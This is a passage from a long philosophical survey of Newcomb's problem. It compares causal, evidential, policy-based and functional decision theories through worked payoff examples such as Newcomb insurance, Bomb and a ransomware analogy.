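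The lesion statistics can fail in the same way. If everyone in some group reasons by CDT and therefore smokes, the rate of lesions among these smokers is just the rate in the group, so smoking is no evidence of who has the lesion. A good predictor stays accurate in such a group, because it foresees that followers of CDT will take both boxes and leaves their opaque boxes empty. The forecast would change if the chooser reasoned differently, but the lesion would not, and this difference justifies drawing the lesion as a chance node. It also justifies treating the DNA test like the lesion, at least if the genes would have been the same whichever rule the chooser had come to follow. But to find out whether the first node would change, we need to know how the correlation arises, and the tree with its probabilities doesn't include that.

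### Confounded chance moves

Ordinary chance moves can be confounded too, so the problem also arises outside exotic cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The drug is useless, and 30% of severe patients and 90% of mild patients recover with or without it. Among the 100 who take the drug, 24 + 18 = 42 recover. Among the 100 who don't, 6 + 72 = 78 recover.

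A tree with two chance moves, drug and then recovery, accurately records what happened here, with recovery probabilities of 42% after the drug and 78% without it. If a new doctor takes over the first move, so that it becomes a decision point, and the rest of the tree stays the same, withholding the drug appears to raise her patients' chance of recovery by 36 percentage points, even though 60% of them will recover whatever she does.

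Adding severity to the tree helps only if it goes in the right place. If severity comes first, with each kind of patient at 50%, the new doctor's tree gives a 60% chance of recovery for either choice. But severity can also go after the drug, with an 80% chance of a severe case among those who took it and 20% among those who didn't. This second tree assigns every combination of drug, severity and recovery the same probability as the first, but it leads to the wrong choice. To choose between the trees, the doctor has to know that severity influences the prescription and not the reverse, which a causal graph shows by the direction of its arrows.

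A defender of trees can reply that every decision tree depends on some judgment of this kind. In the street vendor example, the weather was a chance node because loading umbrellas doesn't cause rain, and AlephNeil's treatment of the lesion is no worse in that respect. But accepting this reply means giving up part of the procedure's appeal, which was that one could settle Newcomb's problem by comparing payoffs, without first agreeing on a theory of what depends on what.

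### A dispute about the model

If so much depends on how one draws the problem, perhaps the two camps have been drawing different problems. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, defend this view. (Benford, a physicist, worked with Newcomb and recalled that Newcomb would take only the closed box: "why fight a God-like being?") They describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who agree on the prizes but disagree about who controls what. Write y for the choice and g for the forecast. The joint probability of the two can be split in either of two ways:

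Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Fearful assumes that the predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy for each choice, and that the chooser sets P(y). Her best strategy is then to take one box with certainty. Realist assumes that the predictor sets P(g) and that the chooser sets the probability of each choice independently of the prediction. Her best strategy is then to take both boxes. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and the chooser maximizes expected utility in each game.

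Wolpert and Benford then prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate for each choice and the chooser tosses a fair coin. The forecast and the choice are both "one box" with probability 0.495 and both "two boxes" with probability 0.495, and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.005. She therefore takes two boxes in 99% of the cases where the forecast was "two boxes" and in 1% of the cases where it was "one box". Her choice depends on the forecast, but Realist requires the two to be independent. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half unless the chooser is certain to take one option. In that case her strategy fixes the probability of each forecast, which Realist leaves to the predictor.

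A longer version of their paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, calls a game "over-played" if some combination of the players' strategies would break the laws of probability, and says this conflict does not depend on how much money is in the boxes. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies the game, and that it then has a single correct answer. If the chooser could first pick which game to play against a perfect predictor, she should pick Realist's game only if its closed box is more than 99.9% likely to be full.

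The proof is sound, but Realist does not represent a follower of CDT well. Realist needs the choice and the forecast to be probabilistically independent. A causalist needs only causal independence, and she grants that the two are correlated because an earlier predisposition influences both. Wolpert and Benford leave out the predisposition to avoid causal notions, which they regard as controversial. If it is included, a single causal graph yields 0.99 for EDT and 0.5 for CDT, which intervenes on the act. Both camps can therefore accept the same graph and probabilities and still disagree about which boxes to take.

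The paper's own variation on the story shows the mismatch. In this version, the "predictor" looks at the choice and only then fills the box, which according to the paper leaves the mathematics unchanged. Realist would now have to believe that she can hide her choice from someone who is watching. A follower of CDT does not believe this, and would take one box.

ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, a notice from a research centre in Warsaw, summarizes a paper in which Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker also deny that the problem is a genuine dilemma. They argue that Newcomb's original wording lacks the causal information needed to fix the probabilities, and that once someone supplies it, the usual theory of rational choice gives one answer. They infer probabilistic independence from the two-boxer's claim that the choice is causally independent of the forecast, so their argument is open to the same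 objection. Burgess defends the problem's legitimacy against other critics, including Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest.

A more modest claim of underspecification is harder to dismiss, because the story gives the predictor's record but not how it works. The forum post *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* replaces the superintelligent predictor with a PhD student from the local university who has somehow got 1,000 predictions right. The record is the same, but many readers will trust it less or look for a different explanation. Most mechanisms make no difference to a follower of CDT, unless she might herself be a simulation. But the mechanism matters a great deal to AlephNeil's procedure, which recommends taking one box if the predictor reads the chooser's reasoning and two if its forecast works like the lesion. One needs to know the mechanism to mark the prediction nodes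 in the procedure's second step.

The commenter in the MIRI exchange, an anonymous defender of mainstream game theory, thought that better modelling would end the dispute. On this view, people go wrong because they don't know how to formalize problems that contain very good predictors, not because their decision theories are wrong. Game theorists would get the right answer once somebody stated such problems precisely. Functional decision theory (FDT) says to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The commenter read it as a method for stating these problems, in which one intervenes on the algorithm instead of the act and then applies standard methods. CDT would then be one response among several to a class of problems that game theory doesn't normally consider.

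Soares disagreed. Game theorists are adamant that rational players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two players who know that they both follow FDT, however, will cooperate. Soares argued that stating the game precisely doesn't remove this difference, because even the phrase "best response" presupposes a view about what would follow from each available act, and how to set up those counterfactuals is "the very point under contention".

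By the end of the exchange, the commenter had accepted that FDT's algorithm is the best one to have in advance. But they added that someone who cares only about their own life from now on should take account of what they have since learned and do whatever is best for them, as CDT recommends.

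## Whether equivalent problems call for the same choice

Anyone who accepts the invariance principle can defend carrying the answer back with a short argument, in which the principle itself is the first premise:

1. Strategically equivalent problems call for corresponding strategies.
2. Newcomb's problem is strategically equivalent to its advance-choice version, in which the chooser binds herself before the prediction.
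3. In the advance-choice version, she should bind herself to take one box.
4. So she should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises. CDT and EDT both endorse premise 3, and a causalist can grant premise 2 if it only says that the average payoffs match. So the dispute is about premise 1, and nobody can combine that premise with CDT. The proof takes two lines:

- With a 99% predictor, CDT recommends only "one box" in the advance-choice version and only "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem.
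- Since $990,000 and $11,000 differ, only one pairing preserves the payoffs, and it matches "one box" with "one box", so a rule that obeys invariance gives the same answer in both problems.

Any rule that satisfies invariance therefore disagrees with CDT in at least one of the two problems. The proof doesn't establish whether to reject invariance or CDT. Someone sure that two-boxing is right can accept premises 2 and 3, deny the conclusion, and so reject invariance.

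### Binding oneself before the prediction

Causalists can also explain why CDT recommends different choices at different times. Suppose the predictor scans the chooser on Monday, and she faces the boxes on Friday. If she binds herself to one box on Sunday, she raises the chance of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99, and her expected winnings rise by $979,000. If she binds herself on Tuesday, the box's contents stay the same and she loses $1,000. CDT recommends binding on Sunday, not binding on Tuesday, and taking both boxes on Friday if she is still free to choose. These recommendations are consistent because binding affects the prediction only if she does it before the scan.

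DiGiovanni (2023) defends this position in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, while discussing how AI systems would bargain. A commitment removes options, so an agent who made one earlier doesn't violate CDT by keeping it. A commenter replied that an agent who can't foresee which puzzles lie ahead would commit herself broadly, and would from then on behave like someone who had rejected CDT. DiGiovanni answered that an agent benefits from being someone whom others treat well once they have observed her, but it doesn't follow that she benefits from doing what would have helped if she had been able to influence their beliefs, when she had no such opportunity. On Tuesday, the chooser could sensibly make a commitment that covers every future scan but not Monday's.

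Supporters of invariance still find it odd that, on Sunday, a follower of CDT would pay almost $979,000 for a device that stops her from making what she will regard on Friday as the rational choice. But people in ordinary situations also pay to prevent choices that would be rational at the time. Two partners in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, would both pay for an enforceable contract, and this doesn't show that defecting without one is a mistake. The comparison works only if the CDT follower's Friday self is enough like another person, which a supporter of invariance will deny.

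### Agreement between plans and later acts

Game theorists have the best-developed case for invariance. Kohlberg and Mertens listed it as one of three conditions that seem necessary for a stable solution of a game, along with iterated dominance (removing dominated strategies round by round) and backward induction (working out the last moves first). According to *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), they held that such conditions should derive from axioms adapted from single-person decision theory. The paper itself uses two invariance axioms, under which adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players to a game does not change its solutions. But if game theory borrowed invariance from the theory of individual choice, the condition's success with games is weak evidence that a single person facing a predictor must obey it.

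An older defence appeals to planning. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) describes and opposes the traditional view, which the game theorist Roger Myerson attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern, that one loses nothing by assuming that all the players form complete plans, simultaneously and independently, when the game begins. This assumption changes Newcomb's problem, because a chooser who plans at the root of the tree does so before the prediction, and is therefore already in the advance-choice version.

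In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) tries to derive the agreement between plans and acts from more basic requirements. He considers decision trees whose branch points are choices, chance events with known probabilities, or uncertain states of the world. He requires behaviour at any later point to be the same whether that point belongs to a larger tree or starts a tree of its own. He also requires that the consequences a person ends up choosing depend only on which consequences are available, not on how the tree is laid out. Together with an assumption of continuity, these requirements imply that the person maximizes expected utility.

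Hammond's trees contain no prediction nodes, and adding one makes his requirements conflict. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying is worth 9 at the outset and refusing is worth 0. If only the available consequences matter, the traveller's problem is equivalent to a single choice between 9 and 0, so she should pay. But if her decision on arriving in town is treated as a separate tree, she is choosing between 9 for paying and 10 for refusing, so she should refuse. She can't satisfy both requirements, even if she always maximizes expected utility.

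The philosopher Edward McClennen had already questioned the requirement about later points, which he called separability. It says that a person should choose at each point as she would if a new problem began there. Its critics and defenders mostly argue about people who don't maximize expected utility. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people report both preferences, but no expected-utility maximizer can have both. She then gets a ticket with a 25% chance of letting her choose between $3,000 in cash and the 80% gamble. Planning in advance, she prefers the gamble, because it gives her a 20% overall chance of $4,000 and the cash gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. But if she reaches the choice, she prefers the cash.

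A "myopic" chooser plans to gamble and then takes the cash. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and considers only plans that she would carry out. McClennen defended "resolute" choice, in which the chooser gambles because that was her plan. Only the resolute chooser treats the ticket exactly like an offer to pick one of the two plans at the start. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* examines arguments that such preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them for profit. McClennen found that these arguments presuppose separability and "plan reduction", the principle that a plan is exactly as good as the prospects it offers.

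The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew a different lesson. As Rabinowicz (1995) reports, he proved that sophisticated choosers with preferences like the ticket holder's must violate "dynamic substitution". This principle says that an acceptable plan stays acceptable if one of its later options is replaced by another that the chooser values equally. Seidenfeld regarded it as a condition of coherence, so he counted the result against the preferences. But a predictor can make substitution fail even for someone with standard preferences. Suppose the rescued traveller cares equally little about the driver and a charity, so that giving either the fare leaves her with 9. If she plans to give it to the charity instead of the driver, the plan's value at the outset falls from 9 to 0, because the driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert.

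Anyone who applies invariance to predictors must therefore let events that didn't happen affect what a chooser does now. Wakker accepts something like this in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, where he proposes a way of updating that follows resolute choice and keeps plans and later acts in agreement. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* expresses the contrary idea when it defines consequentialism as judging an act only by the consequences it may induce. At the boxes, taking the transparent one induces a gain of $1,000. The paper refers readers to Hammond for a fuller account, though Hammond's consequentialism made the layout of the tree irrelevant. The same doctrine can thus support either side, because the two ideas agree in the trees for which Hammond designed it.

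### Newcomb insurance

CDT has trouble with plans even when the choice comes after the prediction. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) with a case he called Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not. A bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

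| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the bet. If the predictor is 99% reliable, betting "accurate" is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and betting "inaccurate" is worth −$24. So she will bet "accurate", whichever boxes she takes. At the first stage, then, taking two boxes yields $25 whatever the prediction was, and taking one yields $200q − $75, where q is her probability that the predictor predicted one box. Taking one box is better if q is above one half. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, because she has reason to make whichever one she expects to make.

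But each of the resulting plans pays $50 less than another available plan in every column of the table. Taking one box and betting "accurate" is worse than taking two and betting "inaccurate", and taking two boxes and betting "accurate" is worse than taking one and betting "inaccurate". Ahmed thought this undermined the simplest argument for two-boxing, which assumes that nobody should choose an act when she can identify an alternative that she knows would leave her better off. He argued that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, where CDT violates it.

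In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the principle tells a person to make the most of her situation, which includes only what she can now control. While choosing boxes she can't also place the later bet, so she should treat it like another agent's act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would be better off defecting while the other cooperated, but neither can bring this about alone, so neither can be faulted for failing to.

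Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be a rational choice for someone who could settle on a whole plan at once, and "rationally implementable" if each of its acts is a rational choice when the time comes to perform it. The two properties differ in Newcomb insurance. For someone choosing a whole plan, none of the four plans is stable. If she leans towards one box and "accurate", she expects the forecast of one box, which makes two boxes and "inaccurate" more attractive. If she then leans towards that plan, she expects the forecast of two boxes and prefers one box and "inaccurate". That choice leads her to expect the forecast of one box again.

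In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to choose the boxes. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. The only choosable plan is now to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". The closed box then has an even chance of holding the $100, so the plan is worth $75. If she decides one act at a time, she can take one box, expect the $100 to be there, and bet "accurate", for a total of $125.

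The two problems have the same strategies and payoffs, and one can be turned into the other just by combining successive moves, which is one of Thompson's transformations. CDT gives different answers to them, at least on Schwarz's preferred version, which allows only the best of the ratifiable options. The chooser does better with less control. If she could commit to her later bet while choosing the boxes, she should decline, because being able to choose a whole plan would be a sign that the predictor had given her worse options.

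A more permissive version of CDT allows any ratifiable option, and the chooser may carry out the coin plan. Schwarz shows that this version lets a person implement every choosable plan, except in some unusual cases where she can't tell what she would do later. His own version can recommend abandoning a plan halfway. Suppose there are two buttons and an infallible predictor. If it foresaw that you would press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. After any other forecast, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. You can't decide in advance to press only the first, because you would then expect to get $15 by pressing neither. Pressing both is the only stable plan. But once you have pressed the first button, you can no longer get the $15, and stopping there becomes a stable choice that pays $12, so you stop even though nothing unexpected has happened.

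Gallow raised a more serious difficulty in the comments on Schwarz's post, and it affects both versions. A chooser picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose she picked A and believes the probability that she will keep it is x. Keeping it is worth $100x − $100, and exchanging it for B is worth $100x − $60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so according to CDT she should pay. She then ends up $60 poorer, with an empty box she could have picked for free at the start. Schwarz thinks she should keep her box if the predictor couldn't foresee how she would resolve her indecision at the first stage. If it could, he agrees that she must pay, and calls the case "still worrying".

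### Commitments that nobody made

In the Sunday case, the chooser made a real commitment while the predictor could still respond. Some arguments for one-boxing appeal instead to a commitment she would have made if she had thought about the problem in time. That hypothetical commitment can't have caused anybody to fill the box, so it gives a follower of CDT no reason to leave the $1,000. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to a plan she actually adopted, and holding her to one she never considered requires a further argument.

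Another proposal is to commit pre-emptively, by resolving today, in general terms, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Its advocate calls the study of such resolutions "commitment theory" and describes one-boxing as cooperation with one's past self. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how to make our later selves depart from them. An everyday analogue is a person who gets up early because she decided to the night before. The proposal does not require believing that a choice can change the past, or that leaving the $1,000 is rational at the time of the choice.

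The advocate considers such a resolution good by definition and thinks it leads to the same choices as FDT. The Monday scan is a counterexample. If the chooser makes her resolution on Tuesday, extending it to Monday's forecast costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. The advocate answers that nobody has yet predicted real people in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true, but Newcomb's chooser can face a predictor that studied her before she heard of the problem.

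It is also unclear what the resolution does once the chooser reaches the boxes. If it works like a binding device, she has no decision left to make, and if it doesn't, she still has to decide whether to keep it. She might keep it because she would give up more than $1,000 to avoid hating herself for breaking it. But then she no longer cares only about money, so the problem isn't Newcomb's, and even CDT recommends taking one box.

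### When the million is in plain view

Up to this point, the chooser at the boxes has known no more than she did when she made her plan. Transparent Newcomb removes that feature. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the chooser would take only that box on seeing it full. A strategy must now specify what she does when she sees a full box and when she sees an empty one. With a 99% accurate forecast, the four strategies have these values at the outset:

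| If the box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

In the advance-choice version, both CDT and EDT recommend the top row. Invariance therefore requires a chooser who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other to leave the $1,000.

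Once the chooser has seen the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. Her choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. The two-line proof therefore works against EDT here as it did against CDT in the ordinary problem. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates the question of what to suppose when considering an act from that of how choices made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. One-boxers in the ordinary problem can disagree about the second question without noticing, because the chooser there receives no information about the box. Many who defend one-boxing because it goes with a full box lose that reason when they can look inside.

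A supporter of invariance can still point to the top row. People who would leave the $1,000 nearly always find the million, and people who would take it nearly always find an empty box. An opponent will say that this is a reason to become someone who leaves the $1,000, but that the reason no longer applies to a person looking at a full box.

### Bomb and the ransomware attack

The philosopher William MacAskill designed Bomb to make following such policies as harmful as possible. A chooser must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and Right is safe but costs $100. A predictor put a deadly bomb in Left if it forecast Right, and left Left empty if it forecast Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It also left a note saying that it forecast Right and that the bomb is in Left. In a later retelling, the predictor is long dead, the chooser can see the bomb, and she is the last person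 in the universe.

For someone who has read the note, taking Left means death and taking Right means losing $100. At the outset, however, she would be comparing policies. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as her life. A policy of taking Right costs $100 in almost every case, while a policy of taking Left even after reading the note costs D only when the predictor errs, for an expected cost of D/10²⁴. Left is the better policy unless D exceeds $10²⁶. People routinely accept much larger risks of death to save much less than $100.

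CDT would choose the policy "Left" in the advance-choice version, so invariance implies that the chooser should take Left with the bomb in front of her. FDT gives the same advice, which MacAskill and other critics consider a decisive objection to FDT. The argument for one-boxing uses the same premises, so a one-boxer who refuses to take Left must find another argument for one-boxing or restrict invariance, for instance to problems in which the chooser learns nothing between planning and acting.

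In 2026 Stuart Armstrong, who defends a modified form of FDT, argued that Bomb seems absurd partly because it disguises a familiar kind of game. He reasons that because the chooser reacts to the note, a predictor that only forecasts what will happen has to write it before making the forecast. But whether there is a bomb depends on the forecast, so a note written that early can't carry information about the bomb. For the note to be informative, the predictor has to work out what the chooser would do if she read it. It then leaves both the note and the bomb if she would go Right, and neither if she would go Left.

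Armstrong then turns the predictor into an extortionist that can encrypt a company's data. The company can pay $100 to recover the data, or refuse and suffer a large loss. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted effort and attracted police attention, so it attacks only if it predicts that the company will pay. It almost never attacks a company known to refuse. Once in a trillion trillion cases, it wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, and the company refuses and loses its data. Armstrong sees this loss as a consequence of a good policy, not a sign of irrationality.

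The rewriting preserves the chooser's payoffs. If losing the data is as bad as losing D, paying costs $100 and refusing has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, as in Bomb. Armstrong adds only the extortionist's cost, which gives the predictor a motive but doesn't change the value of the company's policies.

That the story is now a game doesn't by itself favour refusing, however. Suppose the data are worth $10,000, a refusal costs the extortionist $50, and it has no way to predict the company. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first:

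| | Extortionist attacks | Extortionist stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company would pay | −$100, $100 | $0, $0 |
| Company would refuse | −$10,000, −$50 | $0, $0 |

Paying is never worse for the company and is better if there is an attack. Iterated dominance therefore eliminates refusing, and the extortionist attacks because it expects payment. Backward induction gives the same result, since a company that has already lost its data does better to pay. Kohlberg and Mertens's conditions, including invariance, therefore favour paying in this game. Refusing becomes the better policy only when the extortionist can read the policy and respond to it, which makes the policy work like a commitment made in advance. As in Bomb, the question is then whether the company should act as if it had made a commitment that it never made.

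The new story also gives the chooser reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. A real company may refuse to pay because other criminals may be watching, the same ones may return, and the ransom pays for further attacks. None of these reasons applies in Bomb, where the chooser is the last person in the universe. Armstrong fairly objects that Bomb, by setting a life against $100, pushes people towards the safe option before they have thought about the structure of the case. But the conflict remains when the stakes are lower. If Left only destroyed $10,000 worth of property, a chooser who could see that it was rigged would still lose $9,900 by taking it instead of Right.

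So a fair comparison needs a ransomware attack that is certain never to recur, that nobody else will hear about, and whose ransom funds nothing. Someone who would still refuse to pay has a reason to take Left in Bomb, while someone who would pay treats the two cases alike by taking Right.

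## Choosing a policy, a disposition or an algorithm instead of an act

AlephNeil's procedure changes the problem and then needs the invariance principle to apply the answer to the original. Several theories instead leave Newcomb's problem as stated and change what the chooser evaluates. The chooser considers the consequences of something behind the act, which may be a decision, a disposition, a policy or the output of an algorithm. If this also influences the forecast, the closed box is 99% likely to be full if the chooser takes one box and 1% likely if the chooser takes both. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

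### A decision that causes both the act and the forecast

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that the usual excuse for its poor results, that the predictor rewards irrationality, sounded self-pitying.

The usual causal graph has one node for the act and one for the forecast, with no arrow between them. Spohn adds a "decision node" for the chooser's state of mind as she decides, consisting of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. He calls such a graph reflexive because the chooser's picture of the world now includes her own deciding. Each act has exactly one direct cause, a decision node, but a decision can have other effects, as when people's facial expressions reveal what they intend. If the forecast is also an effect of the decision, deciding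 on one box causes the chooser to take one box and, 99 times in 100, causes the predictor to fill it. All the arrows represent ordinary causation forward in time.

The chooser compares her options in a smaller model, which Spohn derives from the reflexive one in three steps:

1. Delete the decision node. The act and the forecast are still correlated, so join them with an arrow.
2. Point the arrow from the act to the forecast, even though the forecast came first.
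3. Delete any arrow that leads into the act.

She then picks the act h with the highest value of

Σ p_h(w) × u(h, w),

where w runs over the possible courses of events apart from her act, p_h(w) is the probability of w if she does h, and u is her utility. One box comes out ahead. Spohn denies that the arrow from act to forecast represents backward causation. It is a trace of the common cause that he deleted.

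The second step decides the result. Under Spohn's general rule for deleting a common cause, the new arrow follows the order of time, so here it would run from the forecast to the act. The third step would then remove it, and taking two boxes would win by $1,000. Spohn makes an exception and runs the arrow from the act to the forecast, arguing that it shouldn't matter whether a side effect of the decision comes before or after the act. A two-boxer can agree and cut the arrow in both cases, since changing the act alone doesn't change the side effect in either. Keeping the arrow makes sense only if the chooser is selecting a decision and not just an act.

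Spohn's theory differs from EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn advises someone with the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he would advise against having the desire, and so against smoking.

Spohn's case is strongest for the toxin puzzle. In his version, a scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan shows by midnight that you intend to drink the toxin at noon the next day. You therefore have to decide early, and your decision can cause both the scan result and the drinking. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser seems to decide only when she reaches the boxes, after the prediction has been made. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people already have a settled answer to whether polar bears live in Africa even if they have never thought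 about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

Spohn's argument for taking one box is weak, because a small change in the causal graph reverses the advice. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier proposed that some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. A chooser who already knows her decision learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so the act gives her no evidence about what is in the box, and she takes both. Spohn's graph fits a chooser who decided before the prediction was made, while Eells's fits one who decides afterwards in a foreseeable way.

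In AlephNeil's two-move version, the chooser doesn't know which of two moves she is making. Spohn's chooser knows where she is and makes one decision, which has two effects. His theory requires only a forecast that responds to what she has decided, not a copy of her inside the predictor.

### Dispositions and plans for every problem

A disposition lasts longer than a decision and can more easily predate the forecast. Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs a theory that the philosopher David Gauthier put forward in the 1980s. Fisher holds that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have, as assessed from a "critical point" in the agent's history. If the predictor studies the agent after that point, a disposition to take one box causes the million to be there, and one-boxing is rational. If the forecast rests on a snapshot of the world taken before she was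 born, her disposition at the critical point comes too late to influence the forecast, and the argument for one-boxing fails.

Fisher thinks that traditional appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT. He argues that the disposition-based theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

A causalist can accept everything Fisher says about dispositions and still take both boxes. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, recommends a "global" form of CDT that judges acts, dispositions and anything else directly by their own effects. On this view, the best disposition may produce an irrational act. Fisher's chooser judges the act by the disposition that produces it, while MacAskill's assesses the two separately.

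The best disposition also depends on which predictors one is likely to meet. Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million to people it believes are disposed to take two boxes. If some predictors reward this disposition and others reward the disposition to take one box, and all are equally reliable, the better disposition is roughly the one that the more common kind of predictor rewards.

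Christopher Meacham's theory, published in 2010, goes further and evaluates a plan for every decision the agent could ever face. He thought it a regrettable feature of a decision theory if people who follow it act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis written at Oxford, sets out his formula. A comprehensive strategy π assigns an act to every combination of credences, utilities and available acts. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

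Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) × Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) × U(o).

Here ICᵢ is one possible set of initial credences, the credences the agent ought to have before she has any evidence. Cr(ICᵢ) is her present credence that those initial credences are the right ones. The inner sum runs over outcomes o, weighted by their initial probability under π. Meacham deliberately leaves the colon ambiguous so that followers of CDT can read it causally and followers of EDT can read it evidentially. In Newcomb's problem, a strategy that includes one-boxing does better on the evidential reading, and also on the causal reading if the strategy counts as in place before the forecast.

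Because the initial credences contain no observations, the chooser follows the same strategy even after seeing a full box, much as UDT recommends. But that strategy depends on how likely she thought it, before she knew anything, that predictors would reward one-boxers and not two-boxers. Barnett, following the philosopher Preston Greene, objects that one-boxers want to reason from an earlier moment rather than from a state of ignorance. The chooser in Newcomb's problem can imagine herself choosing before the forecast while keeping everything she now knows about the predictor.

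### Policies as physical causes

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, does exactly that. Its graph for Newcomb's problem is the one a two-boxer would draw, with a policy that influences both the act and the forecast. CDT intervenes on the act. Barnett's theory intervenes on the policy:

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) × U(o),

where π_a means "be the kind of agent that does a in this problem". The chooser finds the best policy by its causal effects and performs the act it prescribes, which here is taking one box. Barnett believes that this is equivalent to Spohn's theory but easier to apply, because the values of Spohn's decision node are entire decision situations.

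The calculation is the same as CDT's in the advance-choice version, where the agent really does choose a policy at the start of the story. Here the chooser is already in front of the boxes and evaluates an earlier node as if she were setting it now. She doesn't need the invariance principle, but she does need to believe that she is also choosing what kind of agent she already was when the predictor examined her.

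This belief could lead her to the wrong choice if it covered too much of the past. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her, but people who preregistered last year get $100 off. The best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. She can't remember whether she preregistered, and thinks the probability that she did is p. The expected value of signing up is p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50, so she should sign up only if p is above one half. Barnett's theory gives the same answer, but only because its policies cover the present choice and treat the forgotten one as fixed. Someone has to decide which earlier events a policy controls, just as AlephNeil had to decide which nodes were prediction nodes.

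Under Barnett's criterion, the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a person this is some collection of neurons, and for a program it is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. Without this criterion, the policy in a deterministic universe could be the initial state of the universe, since that state determines what the agent will do.

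By this criterion, the theory recommends smoking in the lesion problem because the lesion influences the policy and isn't an effect of it. By the same reasoning, the theory should recommend taking both boxes against a predictor that relies on a gene, although the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett adopts allows such a predictor. Barnett admits that the line between a person's policy and the factors that shape it looks worryingly arbitrary.

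### The output of an algorithm

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) drops the requirement that the chooser set something physical. On this theory, her reasoning runs an abstract computation, and she should choose as though she were determining its result. Any accurate model of her gives the same result, so if the result were different, the predictor's forecast would be too.

FDT grew out of this theory. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working and add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336, though neither influences the other. The paper says that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, but mere correlation is not. For example, if both calculators happen to be pink, one would still be pink if the other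 had been green.

The formal rules of the two theories differ in two places. CDT picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x),

and FDT picks the one with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is the payoff, x is what the chooser has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations. In G, the node FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of her own decision procedure when it runs on those inputs. FDT intervenes on this output instead of the bodily act. It uses x to pick which output to consider, but doesn't update on x. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the output, so FDT recommends taking one box.

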